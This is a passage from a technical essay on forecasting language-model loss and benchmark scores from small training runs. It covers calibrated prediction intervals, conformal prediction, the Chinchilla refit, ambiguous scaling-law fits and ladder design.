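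That argument is sound, but their correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark score can be much more regular than the results on individual questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 60% between two models. Some results will improve and others will worsen, but if the questions are independent, the score will rise by about 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points in each model's score. Averaging fails when the probabilities of the wrong answers shift together across questions, for example if a larger model develops a general preference for longer answers. The mechanism is also specific to tests with listed choices, so it can't explain the poor forecasts on GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer.

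One possible remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too. These tend to rise with compute, as the probability of the right answer does, so a forecaster has a trend to use. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extrapolate it accurately.

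### Scaling laws against a simple ranking

Skeptics also point to DataDecide, which tested whether scaling laws help developers choose training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data mixtures at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each. They then asked which mixture in each of the 300 possible pairs would produce the 1-billion-parameter model with the better average score on ten benchmarks.

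The baseline simply ranked the mixtures by how well they did at one small size and assumed that the order would stay the same at the target size. With 150-million-parameter models, which take roughly 2% of the target's compute, this picked the better mixture in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The team compared this baseline with eight kinds of scaling law. Most were two-step forecasts with different numbers of fitted parameters, and one predicted accuracy directly from compute. For the same amount of compute, none of the eight led to better choices of mixture than the baseline. That is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't be used to predict a crossover, where one mixture starts behind and later overtakes another. Fitted curves can predict crossovers in principle, but their extra error seems to have canceled out any advantage.

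However, a method can be good at choosing between mixtures and bad at forecasting scores, or the reverse. Suppose two mixtures lead to actual scores of 60% and 62%. Forecasts of 50% and 52% are both off by 10 points but rank the mixtures correctly, while forecasts of 61.5% and 61% are off by at most 1.5 points but rank them in the wrong order. The baseline doesn't produce a score, so a developer who needs to know whether a model will cross a threshold can't use it instead of a scaling law.

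DataDecide is therefore only indirect evidence about score forecasts. It shows that fitted curves were too imprecise to separate similar data mixtures, in models with up to 1 billion parameters trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Magnusson and colleagues also measured how far forecasts were from the actual scores, but they compared forecasting with the baseline only by how often each method picked the better mixture.

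The project supports Schaeffer's account in one respect. In very small models, the probability of the right answer usually predicted the final ranking at least as well as accuracy did. In models within a factor of ten of the target's compute, measures that also take wrong answers into account tended to do better.

### Replies to the skeptics

The most direct reply is that the 39% figure depends on what counts as predictable. In an earlier version of the 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues described the 39% as the share of tasks with a "close fit to linear scaling laws" and said that an S-curve fit the breakthrough tasks better. The final version uses a looser definition of predictable but still counts breakthrough tasks as irregular. The usual two-step forecast already uses an S-curve, so it might forecast some breakthrough tasks well.

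This reply is only partly convincing. An S-curve fits a breakthrough task easily once some models have made the jump. But if all the small models are still on the flat part, as in the example of five guessing models, almost any S-curve will fit. Van Adrichem and colleagues designed their hints for that situation, and they agree that laws fitted directly to accuracy are often unreliable.

Another reply is that the evidence comes from small models. Gadre's largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and DataDecide's had 1 billion, so many tasks may have looked trendless because they were too hard for these models. Poor tuning can also hide a trend. In the 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with different settings for choices such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 settings at each size, they couldn't recover a reliable scaling law for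 loss. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Tuning could therefore explain some of the scatter in earlier studies. But this experiment was about loss, and its authors still regard scaling laws for task scores as unreliable. Developers also have to forecast from small models, so it doesn't help them much that a task might look regular at a larger scale.

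The skeptics accept that better methods may help. Lourie, Hu and Cho say their result applies to current practice, and they compare that practice to early neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. Two later studies show some progress.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the Apple study, explicitly challenges the claim that task forecasts are unreliable. Across its twelve benchmarks, its two-parameter law missed by 2.0 points on average, while a more flexible curve whose slope can change missed by 2.5. But each formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks, which fits the skeptics' view that no single formula suits every task.

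*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, by Hu, Lourie, Cho and two colleagues, replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs to predict how accuracy would develop. On 66 tasks, the network missed by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for S-curves, even though only the S-curves received the true loss. BoolQ remained difficult; the network missed by 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 from always guessing the task's average score. The network also needs accuracies from the first 20% of the run it is forecasting, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start the run.

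### What 39% means for choosing a task

Lourie and colleagues found smooth trends on 18 of 46 tasks, but that share isn't the probability that a forecast will succeed. They judged each trend using all the models at once, rather than hiding the largest models and trying to forecast them, so a task that looks smooth could still produce a bad forecast. The 46 tasks also aren't a random sample of the tasks a developer might care about. Even if they were, 18 out of 46 would be compatible with a true share from about 26% to 54%.

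The figure is more useful as a starting assumption. A developer shouldn't expect accuracy on a particular task to follow a simple curve without evidence about that task. The evidence has to come from the developer's own models, with the same training data, validation text and test format as the target run, because changes in these can alter the trend. A good check is to leave out the largest of the small runs, forecast its score from the others, and see whether the actual score falls inside the prediction interval. Failing this check is a strong reason not to use the curve, but passing it is only weak evidence about a target 100 times larger.

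A developer who only wants to compare training methods can drop the tasks whose forecasts fail, but a safety team often can't, because its threshold concerns a specific capability whether or not the test scores follow a curve. If the scores are irregular, a narrow interval from the small runs is no reason to believe that the target model will stay below the threshold.

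## The case for calibrated intervals in place of point forecasts

Some researchers accept that forecasts will be wrong and try to state in advance how large the errors will be. They judge a forecasting method by how often its intervals contain the actual score, even when the middle of the range is often wrong.

The case for intervals is that decisions depend on how uncertain a forecast is. Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 60% on a test with a safety threshold at 75%. If the 90% interval is 57% to 63%, the developer has good evidence that the model will stay below the threshold. An interval of 40% to 80% around the same forecast includes the threshold, so it doesn't provide that evidence. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues similarly that a point estimate alone is too risky a basis for deciding whether to use more compute.

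The hard part is choosing the width of a prediction interval. Every method has to assume that the target run will resemble earlier runs in some way, and the width it produces leaves out the errors that arise when that assumption is wrong.

| Method | How it sets the width | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | Converts uncertainty about the curve's parameters into uncertainty about the score | The curve has the right shape | A wrong curve; the target run's own noise, unless added |
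| Bootstrap | Refits the curve to many random resamples of the runs | The curve has the right shape, and the runs are a representative sample | The same errors as the delta method |
| Bayesian extrapolation | Weighs many possible curves by how well they fit | The true curve resembles those considered plausible beforehand | Curves that the forecaster ruled out |
| Quantile regression | Trains a model to predict the ends of the range | New runs behave like the runs in the training data | Changes in how runs behave |
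| Split conformal prediction | Uses the sizes of past forecast errors | The next error is comparable to the past ones | Errors that appear or grow at larger scale |

### The delta method

The small runs never determine a curve's parameters exactly. The delta method estimates how much this matters at the target:

variance of the forecast ≈ JᵀΣJ

J lists how much the forecast changes when each parameter rises by one unit. Σ, the covariance matrix, contains the variance of each parameter and the covariance of each pair. A pair's covariance is negative if one parameter tends to be too low when the other is too high.

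The five invented runs from the earlier example show how this works. The fitted line was logit = a + b·x, where x is the exponent of the compute, so for a target at 10²² FLOP, J is (1, 22). The variances of a and b are 144.6s² and 0.4s², and their covariance is −7.6s², where s is the scatter around the line:

JᵀΣJ = s² · (144.6 + 22² · 0.4 − 2 · 22 · 7.6) = 3.8s²

With s = 0.088, the standard error is 0.17 logits, or about 3.7 percentage points near the forecast of 69%. Multiplying by 3.18 for a 95% interval gives 12 points either way. This is nearly the same as the confidence interval from the textbook formula. A prediction interval must also include the target run's own noise, which adds another s² to the variance.

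Without the covariance term, the sum would be 338s² and the interval more than nine times too wide. The parameter a is the line's height at 10⁰ FLOP, far below any real run. If the fitted slope is a little too steep, the fitted a must therefore be much too low, and the two errors nearly cancel at the target. A paper that lists a standard error for each parameter but omits the covariances doesn't give readers enough information to calculate an interval.

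For the loss law L = E + A·C^(−α), the entries of J are the derivatives of L with respect to E, A and α, which are 1, C^(−α) and −A·C^(−α)·ln C. A two-step forecast multiplies the variance of the loss forecast by the square of the S-curve's slope, and the S-curve's own parameters add further variance. The calculation treats the forecast as a linear function of the parameters, which is reasonable when the parameters are well known, but a short ladder may leave E and α so uncertain that the approximation fails.

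### The bootstrap

The bootstrap, which Ivgi and colleagues used for their confidence interval, avoids that approximation. The forecaster draws hundreds of random samples with replacement from the small runs, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the curve to each sample. Adding random noise to each forecast turns the confidence interval into a prediction interval.

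Resampling works poorly with very few runs. With five runs, about one resample in ten contains only one or two distinct runs, which is too few to fit a loss law with three parameters. The noise is also hard to estimate because most developers train each configuration once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reanalyzed a public collection of language-model runs in which only 18 of 232 configurations had repeats. The repeats typically differed by 0.027 nats, but in three configurations they differed by 0.17 to 0.36 nats. A single noise estimate for all configurations would be much too small for those three.

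A larger problem is that every resample uses the same formula. In one experiment, Bryant and Liu trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, often on the same few images many times over. They fitted the standard loss law in N and D, which has no term for repeated data, and used it to forecast the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.4, or 0.331 on the logarithmic scale they used. Over 200 resamples, 95% of the errors lay between 0.328 and 0.334. The error hardly changed because every refit used the same unsuitable formula. A narrow bootstrap interval shows that the forecast doesn't depend much on which runs are in the fit, but the forecast may still be far from the truth. A forecaster can try other formulas, although several may fit the small runs about equally well.

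What the interval is for also matters. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) studied image models that learn by matching a second network's output for different views of the same picture. For each of seven image collections, they fitted four scaling laws to runs that processed up to 50 million images, counting repeats, and used them to forecast the average test accuracy of runs with up to 400 million. At a fixed model size, the extrapolation distance is up to eight.

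They then used a bootstrap to put an interval around each law's average error. When the models trained on ImageNet, the team's own law missed by 9.5 points on average, with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 12.9. The team computed this interval by resampling the 23 held-out results 10,000 times while keeping the fitted law fixed. They trained every model with a single seed, and they state that the intervals leave out uncertainty from random seeds and from fitting the laws.

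That disclosure is useful because a reader might otherwise take 6.2 to 12.9, which is a range for the average error, as the range of likely errors for a new model. A single forecast could miss by 20 points even if the average error were exactly 9.5. The interval may also be too narrow for the average, since runs with different budgets shared their early training and so weren't fully independent.

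The same results show why the scatter around a fitted curve is a poor guide to how wide a prediction interval should be. Of the four laws compared on ImageNet, the team's fitted the small runs best, with an average error of 0.8 points, but forecast the larger runs worst, with an error about 12 times as large.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the width from errors on runs that the forecaster kept out of the fit:

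1. Divide the finished runs into a fitting set and a calibration set of n runs.
2. Fit the curve to the fitting set only.
3. Forecast each calibration run and record the size of the error.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval.
5. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
6. The interval is the target's forecast plus or minus that error.

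If nine calibration runs have errors of 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 3.1, 3.9, 5.0 and 7.6 points, then k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, and the ninth-smallest error, 7.6 points, sets the margin on each side of the forecast. A forecast of 69% becomes an interval of 61.4% to 76.6%.

The formula follows from ranking the errors. If the target's unknown error and the nine calibration errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, the target's error has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest. It therefore has a nine-in-ten chance of being no larger than 7.6, the largest calibration error. With n calibration errors, the chance that the target's error is no larger than the k-th smallest is k/(n + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. The forecaster needs this chance to be at least 1 − α, which gives the formula for k.

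Since there are only n errors to choose from, k can't be larger than n:

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, so n ≥ (1 − α)/α

A 90% interval therefore needs at least 0.9/0.1 = 9 past errors, a 95% interval needs 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a 99% interval needs 0.99/0.01 = 99. With fewer errors, the only interval the method can guarantee is 0% to 100%. These numbers are large for scaling work. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder had 16 runs, so it couldn't support a 95% interval even if all of them went into the calibration set.

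For a safety threshold, a developer mainly cares about scores above the forecast. It can rank the signed errors and use only an upper bound, which requires at least nine errors for 90% coverage. An interval with separate upper and lower limits, each allowing a 5% chance of a miss, requires at least 19.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. A developer whose nine errors happen to be unusually small will get an interval that is too narrow. With nine errors, the chance that the true coverage is below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With 99 errors, the true coverage is usually within about 3 points of 90%.

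When runs are scarce, keeping the calibration runs out of the fit leaves little data for fitting, but reusing them makes the errors look too small. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* examined a related shortcut, in which researchers use the same data to tune and calibrate a conformal method. The loss of coverage was negligible for simple tuning but grew with the complexity of what they tuned.

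### Whether the guarantee survives extrapolation

In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied conformal prediction to forecasts of loss. They simulated data resembling the results of Pythia, a public family of language models, and forecast loss at scales beyond the calibration range. Nominal 95% intervals from ordinary least squares had a joint coverage of 61.3%, while the conformal intervals had 89.7%, against a target of 90%.

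The gap is large, but part of it may come from how they counted coverage. If joint coverage requires every held-out scale to fall inside its interval, ten independent and perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would all contain their results only about 60% of the time. They also describe the least-squares ranges as confidence intervals, which normally leave out the noise in a new run. If the line is correct and the errors are normal, a least-squares prediction interval has the right coverage however far the forecast extrapolates.

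Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim to prove that their intervals have valid coverage for any scaling law, without assumptions about the error distribution. Split conformal prediction requires the errors to be exchangeable, though not normal. They don't mention this condition in their abstract, and extrapolation can easily violate it.

In the earlier example of the test with wrong answer keys, the developer's S-curve forecasts 69% at 100 times the compute, but the true curve gives 61%. Both curves fit the small runs, so forecasts for held-out small runs would typically be off by about 2 points, and the largest of nine errors might be 4. The conformal interval is then 65% to 73%, which excludes the true 61%. More calibration runs of the same size wouldn't help, because their errors would be just as small.

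Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do, doesn't solve this, because it gives every forecast's interval the same relative width. If the calibration runs imply a range of plus or minus 2%, a forecast loss of 2.7 nats gets about 0.054 nats either way, and a forecast of 2.2 at a much larger scale gets 0.044. The interval narrows as the forecast extends further, even though the uncertainty about the curve's slope grows. The good result in simulation is therefore evidence for the method only if real errors behave like the simulated ones as models grow.

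Even a modest chance that the target run's error will be unlike any in the calibration set weakens an interval's coverage guarantee. If a new source of training data, for example, creates a one-in-five chance of this, the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Raising the nominal level can't bring it above 80%.

A better approach is to calibrate on forecasts that extrapolated as far as the new one will. A developer planning a run at 100 times the compute of its ladder would collect errors from earlier forecasts that also extrapolated to 100 times the compute of their ladders. This assumes that the new forecast is comparable to the earlier ones, which is much more plausible than assuming that extrapolation is no harder than interpolation.

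Few forecast errors are available for calibrating intervals. The ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues, for example, has only two main targets. Even if the errors on those two were independent, an interval calibrated on them could guarantee at most 2/3 coverage. Adding benchmarks doesn't solve this, because one model's errors on different benchmarks are often correlated.

DataDecide (Magnusson et al.) already provides more data at small scale, with models of increasing size trained on each of 25 data mixtures. A forecaster could predict the score of each mixture's largest model from the smaller ones and get 25 errors at one extrapolation distance. Those errors are enough to set a 95% interval for a new mixture, if it is comparable to the other 25. They wouldn't show whether the same width is right for a model thousands of times larger.

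### Learning the range from many model families

A developer with only one ladder can also borrow information from other models. Cai and colleagues did this with a dataset of 285 language models from 170 families, scored on 12 benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each family a hidden level of four skills, corresponding roughly to math, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. Within a family, the skills depend on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Each benchmark draws on the skills in different proportions, and an S-curve converts the result into an expected score μ. Actual scores vary around μ with a variance of:

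μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

The constant φ differs between benchmarks, and a smaller value means more scatter. At an expected score of 50%, the standard deviation is 5 points if φ = 99 and 10 points if φ = 24.

Cai and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for models they had left out of the fit, including Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 7B. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores, which is consistent with 95% coverage but would also happen if the intervals were too wide.

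Most of the intervals were narrow, except those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short narratives. Scores on these benchmarks don't rise cleanly with model size, so the statistical model attributes more of the variation to scatter. To confirm this, the team fixed the parameters and family skills at their average values and drew only new scores. The intervals stayed almost as wide, so better estimates of the same parameters would barely narrow them. To narrow them much, a forecaster would need other information about each model that helps predict its score.

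This is a good answer to the skeptics' complaint about irregular tasks. A point forecast for MuSR would look as precise as any other, while the wide interval shows the developer that the forecast is too uncertain to rely on. Pooling model families also helps with the earlier problem of five small models that all score at chance. If stronger models from other families have already learned the task, the fitted curve will include their improvement.

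The test extrapolated to larger models only within families. The fit included smaller versions of each held-out model, such as the 8B version of Llama 3 for the 70B. It also included models from other families with 70 to 180 billion parameters, so the held-out models weren't larger than everything in the data. In a separate calculation of the best model size for a given budget, Cai and colleagues capped models at 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens to avoid extrapolating beyond the data, which a developer training the largest model yet has to do.

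*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* takes a different approach. The developers of its network, NeuNeu, trained it with quantile regression to predict five percentiles of the future score directly, without assuming a distribution of errors. For a percentile τ, a prediction q and an actual score y, the training penalty is:

τ·(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)·(q − y) if it is below

For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each point by which the score exceeds the prediction and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per point when the score is above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per point when the score is below it. These effects balance on average when 10% of scores are above the prediction, so the best prediction is the 90th percentile.

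The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of outcomes, and in tests it contained 77.6%. When the forecast used only past accuracies, without the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens, the range contained 74.6%.

This mainly tested forecasts of later training. Because NeuNeu starts from the first 20% of a run, it never forecast beyond five times the compute already used. Some test models were much larger than those in the training data, with up to 12 billion parameters compared with at most 1 billion. That is encouraging, but NeuNeu was also given early results from each of these larger models.

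The 77.6% coverage is also an average over many models, tasks and checkpoints. For a safety threshold, it matters whether coverage is lower on the largest models and whether the misses are mostly above or below the range.

The NeuNeu paper suggests combining the method with conformal prediction. For example, the forecaster can record how far each calibration score lies outside its predicted range, using negative distances for scores inside it. The forecaster then takes the k-th smallest distance, with k from the same formula as before, and extends both ends of every range by that amount. Uncertain tasks keep their wider ranges, and average coverage is guaranteed if exchangeability holds.

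Bayesian extrapolation relies on a prior, a set of curves that the forecaster considers plausible before seeing any results. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* uses a network with a prior designed for scaling laws to turn a few small runs into a range of possible continuations, and reports reliable predictions even for some highly irregular curves. However, the prior has more influence the further the forecast extends beyond the data. If five small models all score at chance level, the interval will be wide if the prior includes sudden jumps and narrow if it is limited to smooth curves, and the five runs can't show which prior is better.

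### What would settle the matter

None of these tests shows that an interval method has the right coverage for task scores at 100 times the compute of the small runs. To find out, researchers would need to preregister many forecasts, each with an interval, and score them separately at several extrapolation distances.

The number of independent target runs determines how much such a record can show. If a method's true coverage is 90%, the coverage measured over 20 runs has a standard error of 6.7 points, so 90% would be hard to distinguish from 80%. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to 3 points. Using 100 runs at each of the distances 10, 100 and 1,000 would take 300 target runs. Nobody could afford that many at the frontier, but researchers could run targets of around 10²⁰ FLOP with much smaller ladders. They could then use the few available large runs to check whether the errors grow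 with absolute scale.

The record would also have to reward narrow intervals. A standard score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, so lower is better. An interval of 55% to 80% scores 25 if it contains the result. An interval of 64% to 74% scores 10 if the result is 72%, but 70 if the result is 77%. Averaged over many forecasts, this score favors intervals that are narrow but still contain the result about 90% of the time.

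Researchers should report coverage separately for different kinds of tasks. If a method covered every result on the 18 tasks that Lourie and colleagues identified as predictable, it could miss about one in six results on the other 28 and still average 90%. If accuracy rose sharply on five of 50 tasks, a method could miss all five and still reach 90% coverage. A safety threshold may depend on those tasks, so a developer should check coverage on them before relying on the average.

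## Do small runs determine one curve?

Small runs often don't determine one curve. Even if a forecaster has chosen the right formula, different parameter values may fit the small runs about equally well but give different forecasts for the target run.

The loss curve in the earlier example had a floor of 1.7 nats and an exponent of 0.15, and its loss at the largest of the small runs was 2.7 nats. The table compares it with a second invented curve that has a floor of 1.9 nats and an exponent of 0.176.

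| Compute, relative to the largest small run | Loss with floor 1.7 | Loss with floor 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01× | 3.695 | 3.695 |
| 0.1× | 3.113 | 3.098 |
| 1× | 2.700 | 2.700 |
| 100× | 2.201 | 2.256 |
| 10,000× | 1.951 | 2.059 |

The curves differ by less than 0.015 nats across the small runs. Repeated runs typically differed by 0.027 nats in the collection that Bryant and Liu reanalyzed, so a developer with a short ladder couldn't tell which curve was right. The gap between the curves grows to 0.055 nats at 100 times the compute and 0.108 nats at 10,000 times.

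The second curve fits because its higher floor and steeper exponent offset each other over the range of the data. Zhao and Ren make the general point that uncertainty about a fitted law's floor is tied to uncertainty about the curve's height and slope.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted the same law to several independent samples of real training runs, each with 128 runs at model sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but spread apart when extended, because the estimated floor varied widely between samples. They warn that such estimates aren't reliable until the loss curve begins to flatten.

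How the floor is fitted can reverse a conclusion. The same team compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, that differ in where they normalize the model's internal values. The fitted laws implied that "post-norm" would eventually overtake "pre-norm" when each version had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead when they shared one.

### How the standard fit works, and how it can fail

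Researchers usually fit loss with the law that the ladder study used for task loss, which has five unknowns:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

For each small run, they take the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. This is the residual, z, and a value of 0.01 means that the prediction was about 1% too high. The Huber loss turns each residual into a penalty:

z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ·(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

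The usual value of δ is 0.001. The penalty for a 1% miss is then 19 times that for a 0.1% miss, compared with 100 times under squared error, so a few bad runs have less influence on the curve. The average penalty over all runs is called the fitting loss. It measures how well the curve fits the runs and is separate from the language model's own loss.

The L-BFGS algorithm adjusts the five parameters in small steps to reduce the fitting loss. It searches locally, so it may settle on parameters that are better than their neighbors but worse than a distant alternative. To reduce this risk, the standard procedure runs the search from each of 4,500 grid points and keeps the best result. This procedure still gives no lower bound on the fitting loss, so the researcher can't tell how much better the best possible fit would be.

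This procedure went wrong in the study that made it popular. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training data, then used the result to design a model called Chinchilla. In their law, the best model size is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). They reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure and refitted the law. Their estimate of a was 0.513, with an 80% confidence interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the original. The width shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 240 × 50², or 600,000 runs.

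One of the original study's lead authors traced the error to the fitting code, which averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting values were so small that the optimizer stopped too early. It also stopped too early in the bootstrap, so each refit barely moved from its starting point. The refits therefore gave nearly the same answer, which made the interval look extremely precise.

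*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the correction with 115 runs read from the coordinates stored in a figure file. The new interval was about 0.045 wide. The very narrow interval came back when each bootstrap refit started from the solution for the full data. A forecaster should therefore run a full search for every resample, even though starting from the existing solution is faster.

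The two sets of constants give almost the same loss at moderate scale. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both give 2.53 nats. For 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the corrected law gives 1.88 and the original 1.79. The corrected law has a floor of 1.82, so under that law no amount of compute would reach the original forecast of 1.79. In this case the data were enough to choose between the two, because the original constants fit the full set of runs clearly worse and a thorough search would have ruled them out.

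### Fits that the data can't separate

A better search can still leave more than one answer. In *Ambiguous Fits*, published in October 2026, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei refitted the five-parameter law to four published ladders: Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3, the Apple study's models and Delphi. They used the statistical term "Rashomon effect" for cases where very different models explain the same data about equally well.

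For each ladder, they ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points, close to the usual number. The fitting losses were between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. They then looked for other curves that fitted the small runs at least as well as the procedure's curve, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

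These factors are minimums, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme curves by local search, which may have missed equally good curves that disagree even more. Adding more starting points usually, but not always, narrowed the range. On the Llama 3 ladder, a grid of 32 points happened to find a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

Part of the range comes from poor optimization, since many other curves fit the data at least as well as a badly fitted one. To show that the problem remains when the fit is nearly perfect, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial data points between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, with 2% noise, and fitted the simpler law E + A·C^(−α). Two of the fits were within 1% of the lowest possible fitting loss. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

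A tolerance of 1% is strict by ordinary statistical standards. If a forecaster fits three parameters to ten runs by least squares, with normal errors, an approximate 95% confidence region includes every curve whose squared error is up to 186% above the minimum. With five parameters and 81 runs, as in Delphi, the limit is about 15%. The Huber loss would change these numbers somewhat, but a fit 1% worse than the best is practically as believable.

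### A guaranteed range of curves

Local search can find curves that disagree, but it can't prove that there are no others further out. Mlodozeniec and Frei solve this with branch and bound, a method that divides up all the possible parameter values and rules out whole regions at a time:

1. Rewrite the law so that raising any parameter never lowers the predicted loss for a small run. They use the floor, the height of each power-law term at the smallest scale, and e^(−α), which rises as the exponent falls.
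2. Take a box, meaning a range of values for each parameter. Setting every parameter to the bottom of its range gives the lowest loss that any curve in the box predicts for each run, and setting every parameter to the top gives the highest.
3. Compare these limits with the measured losses. If a measured loss is outside the limits, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the gap. Together, the gaps give a lower bound on the fitting loss for the whole box.
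4. Discard the box if this bound is no better than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, split it in half and repeat.
5. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes. Any better fit that remains undiscovered can only be better by less than the tolerance.

Suppose a box has floors from 1.5 to 1.8 nats and, at the smallest run, a power-law term from 0.8 to 1.0. Its curves predict losses from 2.3 to 2.8 for that run. If the measured loss was 3.0, every curve in the box is at least 7% too low. The Huber penalty for misses of this size is roughly proportional to the miss, so if the best fit so far misses ten runs by 0.5% each, this single miss adds a larger penalty than those ten combined, and the box can be discarded.

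A second search finds the range of forecasts. It ranks the boxes by the highest loss each could predict for the target run and examines them highest first, discarding those that can't contain a good fit and splitting the others. When the first remaining box contains only good fits, its highest prediction is the upper limit. A mirror-image search finds the lower limit. Together the limits form a certified envelope, which means that no curve within the chosen tolerance of the best fit can give a forecast outside them if its parameters are in the region searched.

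Each limit for the three-parameter law took less than a minute to compute. The five-parameter law required too much computation at the tolerances needed for the four real ladders, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from local search.

A certified envelope isn't a prediction interval. A tolerance of 1% describes how well the curves fit and has no fixed relation to the probability that the envelope will contain the result. The envelope also doesn't account for noise in the measured losses or in the target run.

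The main limitation is that the guarantee holds only if the true curve follows the chosen formula. In the artificial example, the envelope at 3 × 10²³ FLOP runs from a loss of 0.120 to 0.239, but the true loss there is about 0.045. The points came from two joined power laws with no floor. The fitted law can match the slowing improvement only by adding a floor, so every good fit forecasts too high a loss, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety threshold.

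An envelope is still useful as a minimum range of uncertainty. If well-fitting versions of a single formula give forecasts on both sides of a threshold, a full prediction interval would also have to include that threshold.

### Ladders with one ratio of tokens to parameters

Some of this ambiguity comes from the design of the ladder. Many developers train every small model on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that such a ladder can barely separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. If D = kN for every run, the law becomes:

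L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

Both power-law terms now depend on N alone. If the exponents are equal, they merge:

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α) = E + ψ·N^(−α)

The runs determine ψ, but any A and B that give the same ψ fit equally well. For example, with α = β = 0.35 and k = 20, ψ is about 1,101 when A = 400 and B = 2,000, and about 1,100 when A = 750 and B = 1,000. These two laws agree almost perfectly on every run in the ladder, but at 200 tokens per parameter they differ by 0.14 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters.

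Real exponents are usually close but unequal, which helps only a little. With Chinchilla's published values of about 0.34 and 0.28, a tenfold increase in model size changes the ratio between the two terms by 15%. Kricheli and colleagues calculate that a single-ratio ladder of this kind can leave the confidence interval for A about 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ.

This does not harm a forecast for a target with the same ratio as the ladder. The forecaster can use the reduced law, which replaces A and B with ψ and so has fewer parameters to estimate. The problem arises when the target's ratio is different, which is common because developers often train a smaller model on extra data so that it is cheaper to run. The 7B target in the ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues is an example.

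The remedy is to train at widely separated ratios. Kricheli and colleagues derive a test that a developer can apply before training anything:

V ≥ (1 + m)² / κ

Here V is the variance of k^(−β) over the chosen ratios and m is the average of k^(−2β). κ measures how much more firmly the runs determine the best-determined combination of A and B than the worst-determined one. Lower is better, and the team's target is 100.

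With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 give k^(−β) values of 0.432 and 0.187, so V is 0.0151, above the required 0.0123. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail the test because they give a V of only 0.0061, against a requirement of 0.0128. The test is approximate, and a full calculation for the team's own ten model sizes showed that 20 and 100 would have been acceptable, so a developer should do the full calculation for the planned runs. Putting half of the runs at each end of the range works better than adding ratios in between, because intermediate ratios lower V.

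The team checked 24 published designs, and 13 failed the test at κ = 100. Chinchilla's runs passed easily. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder failed, as did DataDecide, which used a single ratio. DataDecide's failure on this test is unlikely to explain why its fitted laws did no better than a simple ranking, because its target models used the same ratio.

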